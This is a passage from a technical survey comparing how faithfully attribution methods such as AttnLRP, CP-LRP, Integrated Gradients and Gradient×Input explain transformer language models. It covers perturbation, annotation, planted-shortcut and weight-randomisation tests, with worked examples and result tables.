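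The gap cancels the damage caused by removing words only if that damage is the same in both orders. Removing "to" from "The key to the cabinets" may disrupt a model's prediction simply because the result is ungrammatical. A method that ranks "to" highly then gets credit for finding evidence about the verb, although "to" doesn't indicate whether the verb should be singular or plural. One remedy is to train the model on inputs with missing parts, but this takes a lot of compute, and the test then applies to a different model from the one in use.

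Long answers are also a problem for tests that track the likelihood of the original response, such as those of Yuan and colleagues (2026) on vision-language models. The likelihood may fall only because the model would now phrase the same answer differently.

### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes each token separately and puts it back before removing the next. With $x_{\setminus i}$ for the input without token $i$, the score is

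$$\text{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}).$$

In the four-token case, the most relevant token gets a score of 4 − 1 = 3 and the least relevant gets 4 − 3.9 = 0.1. These scores equal the first drops in the two perturbation curves. You and colleagues use the formula as their reference for judging LRP because it relies only on the model's outputs and makes no assumptions about its layers. It needs one forward pass for the original input and one for each token, and its results depend on the choice of replacement.

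Scoring each token by removing it alone fails mainly when several tokens carry the same information. Suppose a review contains "great" twice and two filler words, and the output is 4 as long as one "great" remains and 0 without both. Removing any single token leaves the output at 4, so all four tokens get a score of zero, even though the output depends on "great". Attention self-repair, which Edin and colleagues described inside attention heads, has the same effect.

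The opposite error occurs when two words have an effect only together. If an output of 4 requires both "not" and "bad", erasing either word removes the full 4, so each word scores 4 and the scores sum to 8. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this kind of problem to the assumption in erasure tests that parts of the input contribute independently. They report this assumption without endorsing it.

Perturbation curves handle the repeated word better because the first "great" stays removed when the second is removed. A ranking with both copies at the top gives a MoRF curve of 4, 4, 0, 0, 0 and a LeRF curve of 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, for a mean gap of 1.6. A ranking with one copy at the top and the other at the bottom gives 4, 4, 4, 4, 0 in both orders, so its gap is zero.

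Shapley values, which average each token's contribution over all orders of adding the tokens, give 2 to each word in both of these cases. But the number of token subsets doubles with every additional token. Blücher and colleagues divided their pictures into only 25 regions so that their estimates would converge, and even that gives about 33.6 million subsets.

A method that looks faithful on one measure may not on another. You et al. report that CP-LRP agrees better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP does, although AttnLRP does better on perturbation curves. Part of that disagreement may come from the measures themselves, since leave-one-out tests the effect of removing a single token, while perturbation curves test a whole ranking of tokens.

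### Annotated evidence

A different approach avoids altered inputs by comparing the scores with words that should matter. Arras and colleagues (2025) use the subject of the verb in their agreement sentences, so the annotated word in "The key to the cabinets" is "key". Suppose a method gives these invented scores to the difference between the "is" and "are" logits:

| The | key | to | the | cabinets |
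|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 4 |

The pointing game checks whether an annotated token has one of the $k$ highest scores. Arras and colleagues use $k = 2$, so this example counts as a hit, but it would be a miss with $k = 1$. The reciprocal rank is one divided by the position of the highest-ranked annotated token, here 1/2. Relevance mass is the annotated tokens' share of all positive relevance, here 3/8 because the positive scores sum to 8.

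Of the three measures, relevance mass penalizes background noise the most. If "cabinets" scored 2.9 and a hundred other tokens scored 0.1 each, "key" would still rank first, but it would have less than a fifth of the positive relevance.

Arras and colleagues also tried a measure based on signs, in which positive relevance on the subject and zero or negative relevance everywhere else count as correct. Random scores reached 0.50, while CP-LRP and AttnLRP stayed below 0.45 on all six models. Both methods did far better than chance on the pointing game, so Arras and colleagues conclude that the sign measure rests on a wrong assumption. Words other than the subject can also support a verb form.

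Chance levels also differ between models. Random scores succeeded in the top-2 pointing game in 8 per cent of cases with BERT and 24 to 28 per cent with the GPT-2 and Llama models, because BERT's inputs are longer. A higher raw success rate on one model therefore does not show that a method explains that model better than another.

Wrong annotations can lower a method's score considerably. An earlier benchmark annotated the first subject in each sentence, even if it belonged to a different verb. On that benchmark, ALTI-Logit had a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.60 for the smallest GPT-2 model. Arras and colleagues measured 0.81 with corrected subjects.

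Even correct annotations mark only the evidence a person would use. If the model predicted "is" from other evidence, a faithful attribution would highlight that evidence and score lower. Arras and colleagues reduce this risk by using only sentences in which the model predicted the correct form, but a correct prediction does not prove that the model used the subject. In "These keys", for example, the model could get the number from "These" instead of "keys".

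The assumption is weaker for question answering. Achtibat and colleagues compared relevance with the answer's position in SQuAD v2 passages. They acknowledge that the model does not rely only on the annotated answer, but consider the comparison good enough to show a trend. A model must also use the question to find the answer, so a faithful attribution should assign some relevance to words outside the annotated answer. By the definitions above, such results are evidence of plausibility, and they are evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that the model uses the annotated words.

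### Planted shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues make that assumption testable by adding the evidence themselves. They add new tokens, such as #0 and #1, to the vocabulary and insert them into copies of existing texts. These tokens alone determine the label of each copy. The copies enlarge the training data by 20 per cent.

The simplest shortcut is a single token that indicates the label. In a harder version, the tokens #0 and #1 indicate the label only if a third token is also present. In another, #0 and #1 both appear, and their order determines the label.

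Two accuracy checks show whether the model has learned the shortcut. Models trained with planted examples scored at least 99.7 per cent on test texts that all contained a shortcut, while models trained on the original data scored 50 per cent, which is chance. The planted tokens must therefore account for the difference. The models trained with planted examples still resembled normal classifiers, because their performance on ordinary texts fell by 0.6 percentage points or less on average.

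Bastings and colleagues measure success by precision, the share of planted tokens that a method places at the top of its ranking. They also record how far down the ranking the last planted token appears. Two ways of summarising a gradient had similar precision on one dataset, 0.56 and 0.60, but needed 13 and 21 tokens respectively to find both planted words.

This reference is better founded than an annotation, but in the three-token version the two checks do not confirm that the model uses the third token. Every text in the planted test set contains that token, so a model that ignored it and followed #0 or #1 alone would pass both checks. Bastings and colleagues discourage this during training by scattering single shortcut tokens through ordinary texts without changing the labels, which penalizes a model for ignoring the third token.

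The results depended strongly on the model. Gradient×Input always found a single planted token in a recurrent network, but in BERT its precision fell as low as 0.29. The comparison did not include LRP and covered only binary classifiers. A planted token is also an unusually strong cue. A method that finds it can expose a decisive word, which is useful for debugging, but may not divide credit well among the many weak cues in an ordinary sentence.

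### Weight randomisation

The remaining test changes the model instead of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working backward, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They also compared the trained model's heatmaps with those of a model trained on randomly shuffled labels. If a heatmap barely changes in either comparison, it cannot depend much on what the model has learned.

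Plain gradients passed these checks, but Guided Backpropagation, a variant that blocks negative signals at each ReLU, did not. Its heatmaps still showed the outlines of objects after the upper layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without a trained model. They warn that a heatmap's visual appeal does not reliably show whether it explains the network.

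Binder and colleagues (2023), who include several of LRP's original developers, object to using the checks to rank methods. Their paper, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, shows that uninformative noise can get excellent results. Noise changes completely from one run to the next, so it looks highly sensitive to the weights.

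They also argue that a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same when only some layers are randomised. The layers below the random ones still work as before, and their strong activations tend to remain influential. Suppose two units have activations of 10 and 1, and each feeds the output through a random weight from the same normal distribution centred on zero. The first unit makes the larger contribution, in absolute size, in about 94 per cent of draws. In those draws, an attribution that still highlights the first unit's inputs is also correct for the randomised model.

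A heatmap that stays the same after every weight has been randomised still fails the test despite this objection, but the objection does undermine the idea that more change is better. It is stronger for transformers because residual connections carry the token vectors past the randomised blocks. When a heatmap changes little, perturbation curves for the randomised model can help show whether the method is insensitive to the weights or the model still depends on the same tokens. If the original heatmap's ranking still predicts which tokens affect the randomised model's output, the similarity is not a sign of failure.

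## Tests against gradient-based methods

Papers that introduce an attribution method usually report a test in which that method performs best. Ali and colleagues found CP-LRP best in 2022, and Achtibat and colleagues found AttnLRP best in 2024. ALTI-Logit, a related method from 2023, also came first in its developers' comparison, as Arras and colleagues note. Good results in other researchers' tests are therefore better evidence. On text, AttnLRP has beaten Gradient×Input by a wide margin in both its developers' tests and independent ones, but its lead over the best gradient-based methods depends on the model and the task.

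### The 2024 tests by AttnLRP's developers

Achtibat and colleagues tested faithfulness on LLaMA 2-7b with 4,000 randomly chosen samples. For IMDB film reviews, they kept the model fixed and trained a new final layer, which classified 93 per cent of validation reviews correctly. For Wikipedia, they gave the model the first 512 tokens of an article and had it predict the next word. The score is again the area between the two perturbation curves.

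The tests on Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL used SQuAD v2 questions that the model had answered correctly. As in the ablation, the table gives the accuracy of the top token, with the overlap in brackets.

| Method | LLaMA 2-7b, IMDB | LLaMA 2-7b, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, SQuAD v2 | Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 (0.09) | 0.03 (0.08) |
| Gradient×Input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 (0.35) | 0.60 (0.39) |
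| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 (0.44) | 0.10 (0.16) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | −2.22 | 0.47 (0.24) | 0.05 (0.09) |
| Grad-CAM (last attention map) | −0.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 (0.72) | 0.81 (0.70) |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 (0.10) | 0.02 (0.08) |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 (0.40) | 0.94 (0.53) |
| AtMan | −0.20 | 3.31 | 0.86 (0.83) | 0.88 (0.80) |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 (0.40) | 0.91 (0.83) |
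| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 (0.72) | 0.94 (0.84) |

Gradient×Input was barely better than chance on LLaMA 2-7b, with a score of 0.18 on Wikipedia and a standard error of 0.13. Some methods did worse than chance, which means removing the tokens they ranked lowest did more damage than removing the ones they ranked highest. Attention rollout's bias towards the start of the text probably explains its score of −3.49 on Wikipedia, where the next word often depends on the words just before it.

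Gradient-weighted rollout, the second method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf, was the strongest competitor. Although it uses no LRP rules, it reached 90 per cent of AttnLRP's score on Wikipedia and clearly beat CP-LRP. On the film reviews it reached only 64 per cent of AttnLRP's score. Its Wikipedia average covers slightly fewer texts, because Achtibat and colleagues dropped samples for which it returned invalid numbers.

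On question answering, gradient-weighted rollout nearly matched AttnLRP on Mixtral (0.91 against 0.96) and equalled it on Flan-T5-XL when only the top token was considered. The methods differed more in overlap, where gradient-weighted rollout scored 0.40 on Mixtral and AttnLRP scored 0.72. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the lower score to background noise. AtMan had a higher overlap than AttnLRP on Mixtral, but the question-answering tests measure plausibility, and AtMan did worse than chance on the film reviews, which test faithfulness.

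The choice of LRP rules mattered as much as the choice between LRP and gradients. On Mixtral, CP-LRP found the answer less often than Gradient×Input did.

Achtibat and colleagues tuned several competitors on a subset of the data, including the noise level of SmoothGrad and the suppression strength of AtMan. They ran Integrated Gradients with its default of 20 steps. When the Gradient×Input heatmaps for Flan-T5-XL looked inverted, they tried reversing the signs on a subset, but this did not improve the results. They left out the LRP variants of Voita and colleagues and of Chefer, Gur and Wolf because they were numerically unstable.

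Lee and Millan Arias later reported similar SQuAD v2 results for their DynamicLRP. The token it ranked highest was inside the annotated answer in 93.7 per cent of cases on RoBERTa-large and 95.1 per cent on Flan-T5-large. Measured against the model's own answer, the figures were 97.5 and 98.6 per cent. Those models answer by choosing the start and end positions of a span in the text, so a residual connection leads from each output straight back to a token of the answer. High accuracy is therefore less surprising than it would be for a model that generates its answer. The text experiments include no gradient-based method, so they don't show an advantage over one.

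### Subject-verb agreement

Arras and colleagues compared the methods on their subject-verb agreement dataset of about 29,000 sentences, in which a model chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They checked how highly each method ranked the verb's subject. Their group at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute also developed AttnLRP, and the two papers share two authors. AttnLRP's results were mixed, however, and it came third on GPT-2.

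ALTI-Logit divides the logit into what each attention block and each MLP adds to the last position's vector, and then divides the attention blocks' contributions among the token positions while holding attention weights and normalisation denominators constant. It traces those positions back to the input tokens by multiplying matrices of token contributions across the layers, but does not pass the MLPs' contributions on to any token. If biases are ignored, the result is

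$$\sum_t R_t + \sum_l M_l = \text{logit},$$

where $R_t$ is the score of token $t$ and $M_l$ is the contribution of the MLP in layer $l$ at the last position. A token that affected the output through one of those MLPs gets no credit for that effect. CP-LRP makes the same simplifications in attention and normalisation, but it also propagates relevance through the MLPs.

The gradient-based methods were Gradient×Input and a plain gradient norm, which adds up the absolute values or the squares of a token's derivatives. Arras and colleagues tried both versions of the norm and reported the better one. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank of the subject:

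| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| CP-LRP | 0.637 | 0.521 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.580 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| Gradient norm | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.316 | 0.249 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
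| Random | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

AttnLRP had a clear lead on the Llama models, and ALTI-Logit had one on GPT-2. The gradient norm was slightly ahead of AttnLRP on BERT-base, slightly behind it on BERT-large, and close to chance on Llama. Gradient×Input did better than chance on BERT, but not on GPT-2 small.

The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure. On both GPT-2 models, CP-LRP placed a larger share of its positive relevance on the subject than ALTI-Logit did (0.367 against 0.342 on the small model). On BERT-base, AttnLRP and the gradient norm each ranked the subject among the top two tokens in 77.5 per cent of cases.

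Arras and colleagues cannot explain why the results differ so much between model families with such similar components. The gated MLPs in Llama may account for part of AttnLRP's lead there, because the gate rule had a large effect in the 2024 ablation. But gating cannot explain why AttnLRP beat CP-LRP on only one of BERT and GPT-2, since both have plain MLPs. ALTI-Logit may have dropped on Llama because it was written for GPT-2 and similar models, and Arras and colleagues adapted it to Llama without its developers.

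The start-of-text marker may also affect the rankings. On Llama-3.2-1B, CP-LRP and ALTI-Logit each put the subject among the top two tokens in 69 per cent of cases. Combined with the mean reciprocal rank, this figure implies that CP-LRP ranked the subject first in at most about 38 per cent of cases, whereas AttnLRP must have done so in at least two thirds. CP-LRP therefore often ranked another token first. In the example heatmaps from this model, ALTI-Logit gave the start marker a high score, as CP-LRP did in the Everest passage. Ranking the words again without the marker would show how much of AttnLRP's lead depends on it.

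### Tests on newer models

Edin and colleagues ran the broadest comparison from outside the Fraunhofer group. They wanted to show the merits of GIM, their own method with the modified softmax step, so they had no reason to favour AttnLRP over the older gradient methods. They tested seven instruction-tuned models on six datasets covering question answering, fact checking, sentiment and hate speech. The methods included Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which propagates the differences between activations on the actual input and on a reference input.

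Their two measures are comprehensiveness, which is how far the output falls after the removal of the highest-ranked tokens, and sufficiency, which is how far it falls when only those tokens remain. A faithful ranking should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The table averages their comprehensiveness scores over the six datasets:

| Method | Gemma-2 2B | LLaMA-3.2 1B | LLaMA-3.2 3B | LLaMA-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Qwen-2.5 3B |
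|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| AttnLRP | – | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| GIM | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

On the LLaMA and Qwen models, AttnLRP beat all three older methods in 56 of 60 comparisons (five models, six datasets and two measures). Three of the four exceptions involve Qwen-2.5 3B. On tweets, for example, that model's comprehensiveness was 0.75 with DeepLIFT, 0.73 with Gradient×Input and 0.66 with AttnLRP. In the fourth, on LLaMA-3.2 3B, Integrated Gradients narrowly beat AttnLRP on sufficiency, where lower is better, scoring 0.59 to AttnLRP's 0.61.

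Integrated Gradients did much better on Gemma-2 2B, where it nearly matched GIM and beat it in comprehensiveness on three of the six datasets. The test included no version of AttnLRP for Gemma, so it is unclear whether AttnLRP would have done better. On the larger Gemma-2 9B, Integrated Gradients averaged 0.32 and GIM 0.42.

Integrated Gradients also did much better than Gradient×Input in the tests in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* on factual prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one of three masking settings, the difference between the paper's two scores was 61.6 for Integrated Gradients and 29.2 for Gradient×Input. The paper lists no LRP method among its baselines for scoring tokens.

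*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* tests the methods on actual errors. Researchers at Microsoft and the Southern University of Science and Technology took 60 cases in which a model had produced a wrong token, from benchmarks of instruction following, coding, mathematics and tasks for AI agents. They masked the highest-scoring input tokens until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice:

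| Method | Average tokens masked | Cases changed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

In one case, the user asked for an itinerary for a trip to Japan, written in Shakespearean style without commas, but the model used a comma. The gradient gave its highest scores to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean". Both LRP methods gave more weight to "not allowed" and "commas", which state the instruction the model broke.

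These researchers developed neither LRP method, but they had already chosen AttnLRP as their main tool. They describe the difference between AttnLRP and CP-LRP as marginal. The test has no random baseline, so it is unclear how often masking two arbitrary tokens would have changed the output. The model can also move away from the wrong token without giving a correct answer. The only gradient-based competitor was a plain gradient, so the test does not show how Integrated Gradients or gradient-weighted rollout would have performed.

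The 60 cases are also a selective sample. The researchers kept only errors for which they could find a different token that would have corrected the error. For the agent tasks, this and other filters left 17 per cent of the original failures. The errors they kept may be easier to trace to a few input tokens than the ones they excluded.

### Noise or misplaced credit

Achtibat and colleagues attribute the low scores to noisy gradients. Noise is likely a problem in deep networks, but it does not explain the text results well on its own. SmoothGrad is meant to reduce this noise, yet it did worse than chance on Wikipedia. This may be partly because a word's embedding plus random noise corresponds to no word, so SmoothGrad averages gradients over inputs that the model never receives in normal use.

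*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that noise can also build up when a gradient method explains an answer of several tokens, as it computes scores for one generated token after another. This cannot explain the low scores on LLaMA 2-7b, where each explanation covers a single prediction.

The ablation by Edin and colleagues points to a more specific cause. Like AttnLRP, GIM holds the normalisation denominator constant and halves the gradient at products. On LLaMA-3.2 1B, GIM's average comprehensiveness was 0.68. It fell to 0.46 without the constant denominator and to 0.52 without the halving. Gradient×Input has neither correction and scored 0.35. Restoring the ordinary softmax gradient, which makes GIM almost the same as AttnLRP, lowered GIM's score only to 0.65.

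Doubling every token's score would not change the ranking, so the halving must help by changing the balance between tokens. Suppose one token adds 6 to the output directly, and a second token supplies both factors of the product 2 × 2, which adds 4. Gradient×Input gives the first token 6 and the second 8, because it counts the product once for each factor. It ranks the second token higher, although removing the first would lower the output more. Halving the product's score corrects the scores to 6 and 4. Averaging over noisy inputs would not remove this error, because it is systematic.

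The normalisation rule did not help everywhere. On Qwen-2.5 3B, letting the gradient pass through the denominator raised GIM's average comprehensiveness from 0.69 to 0.77 but worsened sufficiency from 0.40 to 0.47. Gradient×Input had its best average on this model, perhaps partly because letting the gradient through the denominator does less harm there. Removing the halving on the same model cut GIM's comprehensiveness to 0.33.

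### Steps and baselines in Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients needs a finite number of steps in practice. With $m$ steps, the formula that Achtibat and colleagues used is

$$R_i \approx (x_i - \bar x_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big(\bar x + \frac{k}{m}(x - \bar x)\Big).$$

With one step and a baseline of zero, this is Gradient×Input, as *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) also notes. More steps help when the slope at the actual input differs from the slope along the rest of the path. For example, the function from the first section rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$, one step gives a score of 0, while 20 steps give 0.9, close to the correct value of 1.

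Normalisation can make even 20 steps too few. Suppose the path runs from zero to the vector (3, 4), and the output is the first entry after RMSNorm, 0.85. The first of 20 steps evaluates the gradient at (0.15, 0.2), where the output is already 0.85. Almost all of the rise happens before that, in the first thousandth of the path (with $\delta = 10^{-6}$), so the two scores add up to about 0.00003 instead of 0.85. In a real model, the rise may be more gradual because token embeddings can have much smaller entries, which gives $\delta$ more influence.

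A user can detect this error by comparing the sum of the scores with the change in the output between the baseline and the input. If the two differ, more steps or a different baseline may help. The 2024 comparison on LLaMA 2-7b used a single setting, so a better-tuned version might have come closer to AttnLRP. But with 20 steps, the method already takes about 20 times as much computation as Gradient×Input.

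The choice of baseline is harder to check. Replacing a word with a vector of zeros is a different comparison from replacing it with the embedding of a space, and either can give a complete set of scores. Arras and colleagues report that such settings have strongly affected explanations in computer vision, where a baseline of zero can be a poor choice. This dependence may contribute to the method's uneven results on text. On SQuAD v2, the method found the answer in 68 per cent of cases on Mixtral and 10 per cent on Flan-T5-XL. Its average comprehensiveness ranged from 0.07 on Qwen-2.5 1.5B to 0.59 on LLaMA-3.2 3B.

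### Sensitivity and contribution

Gradient-based methods and LRP would still disagree somewhat even with perfect gradients, because they measure different things. Arras and colleagues explain that a gradient identifies inputs for which a slight change would strongly affect the output. Decomposition methods such as LRP divide the model's actual output among the inputs, which requires simplifying parts of the model.

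Gradient×Input can give a token a score of zero even when the model's output is sensitive to it. Suppose the token's embedding is (4, 3) and the gradient is (3, −4). The products, 12 and −12, sum to 0, while the gradient norm, taken as the sum of absolute values, is 7. Normalisation makes such cancellation more likely, especially in BERT. This may be why the gradient norm reached 0.718 on BERT-base while Gradient×Input reached only 0.316. However, Gradient×Input ranked words fairly well in the 2022 sentiment tests on BERT-type models, so cancellation does not always spoil the ranking.

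The agreement task may also suit measures of sensitivity, such as the gradient norm. In "The key to the cabinets", moving the representation of "key" towards "keys" should weaken the preference for "is", so a sensitivity measure can find the subject without measuring how much it contributed to the logit. However, the gradient norm cannot replace LRP, because it has no sign and cannot show that "cabinets" favoured the plural.

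Perturbation tests measure the effect of removing a token, which is a large change, so neither the slope at the original input nor an LRP score has to predict it. For example, both are zero on the flat part of the function from the first section, although removing the input there lowers the output from 1 to 0. AttnLRP's better results on language models therefore cannot come from a general ability to detect an input's effect in flat regions. The ablation of GIM suggests that they come largely from AttnLRP's treatment of products and normalisation.

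## Equivalent networks, unequal scores, and disagreement with token removal

Two networks can compute the same function in different ways, for example by multiplying three numbers in a different order. Implementation invariance requires that both receive the same attribution. Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients meet this requirement because the derivative of the output with respect to the input depends only on the function. LRP can violate it because its rules use the network's intermediate values. You et al. showed in 2025 that AttnLRP violates it when a network multiplies values. They also found that, on BERT, AttnLRP agreed less well with leave-one-out than CP-LRP did.

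### Three factors and two groupings

Suppose a network computes 2·3·4 = 24 and the output has relevance 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the uniform rule splits the output's relevance equally between the 4 and the intermediate product 6, so each gets 12. It then splits the intermediate product's 12 equally between the 2 and the 3, which get 6 each. If the network multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 gets 12, and the 3 and the 4 get 6 each.

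| Method | 2 | 3 | 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, (2·3)·4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| AttnLRP, 2·(3·4) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Gradient×Input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Setting any factor to zero reduces the product from 24 to 0, so nothing in the function justifies ranking one factor above the others. Both AttnLRP results conserve relevance, so a conservation check cannot detect the problem.

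The objection is older than transformers. As You and colleagues recount, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan raised it in 2017 with two equivalent networks that arrange their ReLUs differently. A simple pair of this kind is

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - x_2\big),$$

which agree whenever $x_2$ is not negative. At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, both return 1. Suppose a rule gives the bias nothing and divides all the relevance between the inputs. In the first network, the contributions 3 and −1 receive 1.5 and −0.5. In the second, the contributions are 2 and −1, so the inputs receive 2 and −1.

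The epsilon rule, which assigns part of the relevance to the bias, gives scores of 3 and −1 in both networks. The scores match because the rule equals Gradient×Input when the only nonlinearities are ReLUs. Whether LRP violates implementation invariance therefore depends on the rule, and AttnLRP can violate it because it splits relevance equally at products.

### Linear attention on handwritten digits

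Without the softmax, attention is a product of three matrices, and a network can compute it as $(QK^\top)V$ or as $Q(K^\top V)$. With the first grouping, the uniform rule gives half the relevance to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys. With the second, it gives half to the queries and a quarter each to the keys and values.

You et al. built both versions with the same weights. The networks processed 14-by-14-pixel images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, as sequences of 196 pixels, and classified 85 per cent correctly. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, while Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out each gave both networks identical scores (1.00).

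Integrated Gradients gave matching scores for the two networks, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out. AttnLRP's correlation with leave-one-out was 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other. You et al. conclude that implementation invariance is not enough for faithfulness.

The negative figure may partly come from how they prepared the scores, which they describe as dividing each set by its sum before computing the correlation. Dividing by a negative sum reverses the order of the scores. For example, 2, 1 and −4 become −2, −1 and 4. The correlation therefore changes sign whenever exactly one of the two sums is negative, and an average over images can mix reversed and unreversed cases. The same preparation affects the results on BERT.

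The test did not include CP-LRP, but its value-only rule should pass. Holding the queries and keys constant makes the output linear in the values, and the epsilon rule gives the same scores no matter how a chain of linear steps is grouped.

### Products in real transformers

Standard attention does not allow this regrouping because the softmax must be applied to $QK^\top$ before the multiplication by $V$. You et al. acknowledge this and say only that standard attention may have a similar problem with other operations.

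A better candidate is the gated MLP of the Llama models. SiLU is the product $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, so the layer multiplies $z$, $\sigma(z)$ and the signal $u$. In the earlier example, with $z = 2$ and $u = 3$, the product is 5.285. AttnLRP treats the SiLU as one function and gives 2.642 to each side. A program could instead compute $z\cdot(\sigma(z)\,u)$ and apply the uniform rule at both multiplications. If the sigmoid's share then passes to $z$ under the identity rule, the gate's input receives 3.964 and the signal 1.321. The output is the same, but the token feeding the gate now has three times the relevance of the token feeding the signal.

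A different rule for sharing relevance can make the shares independent of how the factors are grouped. In *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) study rules that conserve relevance, treat both factors alike and use only the factors' values. They state that, for factors above 1, the only continuous rule of this kind that gives the same shares under any grouping divides relevance in proportion to the factors' logarithms. For factors of 2, 3 and 4, this divides a relevance of 24 into shares of about 5.2, 8.3 and 10.5.

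This rule is unsuitable for attention because attention weights are normally below 1 and so have negative logarithms. In the product 2 × 0.5, for example, the logarithms sum to zero, so the shares are undefined.

The other option is to treat the factors differently. Xiong and colleagues prove that if all relevance goes to a designated signal, as in CP-LRP, the result doesn't depend on how the scalars multiplying that signal are grouped. They compared this rule with an equal split in networks that represent data in curved space. On MNIST, removing the highest-ranked pixels lowered the predicted probability by an average of 0.670 under the all-to-signal rule and 0.562 under the equal split. On recordings from electrodes in the brain, the two rules were nearly tied, at 0.313 and 0.310. On small colour photographs, the all-to-signal rule scored 0.637 and the equal split 0.588, but random rankings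 scored higher than both, at 0.664.

These networks contain no attention, and the multiplier is a geometric scaling factor that depends on the signal's length. Treating such a factor as a constant is easier to justify than ignoring a query that determines which token a head attends to.

### Leave-one-out on BERT

In their main experiment, You and colleagues used BERT-base classifiers for SST, a set of short film-review excerpts, and for the longer IMDB reviews. They masked each token in attention to compute its leave-one-out effect on the predicted class's logit, then correlated these effects with each method's scores. The gap is again the one between the two perturbation curves.

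| Method | SST: correlation | SST: gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | – | 0.78 | – | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP has a large advantage in correlation on SST and almost none on IMDB. You and colleagues suggest that longer reviews contain more correlated words. In the perturbation tests on BERT, AttnLRP beats CP-LRP only on SST, by just 0.04, and CP-LRP has the larger gap on IMDB, although the paper's introduction describes CP-LRP as weaker on perturbation tests.

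The first row casts doubt on leave-one-out as the reference. On IMDB, the leave-one-out ranking predicts the effect of removing many tokens far less well than either LRP method does, with a gap of 3.14 against more than 6. A method that agreed perfectly with leave-one-out would therefore have done worse than both on the perturbation test. A likely reason for leave-one-out's lower score is that it misses repeated evidence. It also removes one token at a time, while the IMDB perturbation curves remove blocks of 16.

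### Which layers matter

To locate the difference, You and colleagues started from AttnLRP and switched some of BERT's 12 layers to the CP-LRP treatment of attention:

| Layers switched | SST: correlation | SST: gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 1–6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
| 1–9 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 6.41 |
| 10 only | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 6.49 |
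| 10–12 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 6.72 |
| 7–12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 2–12 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 6.76 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, the correlation rises most when the switch covers the middle and later layers, and switching only layers 7 to 12 does slightly better than switching every layer. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in those layers.

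The IMDB results do not support this conclusion. Switching layers 10 to 12 lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.21 but raised the perturbation gap from 6.36 to 6.72, so the change was an improvement by only one of the two measures. The SST gaps also vary erratically. Adding layer 1 to the switched layers lowered the gap from 0.98 to 0.79, a drop nearly five times the 0.04 difference between AttnLRP and CP-LRP. The tables give no error bars, and that 0.04 difference is probably not meaningful.

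### Two suggested causes in the softmax

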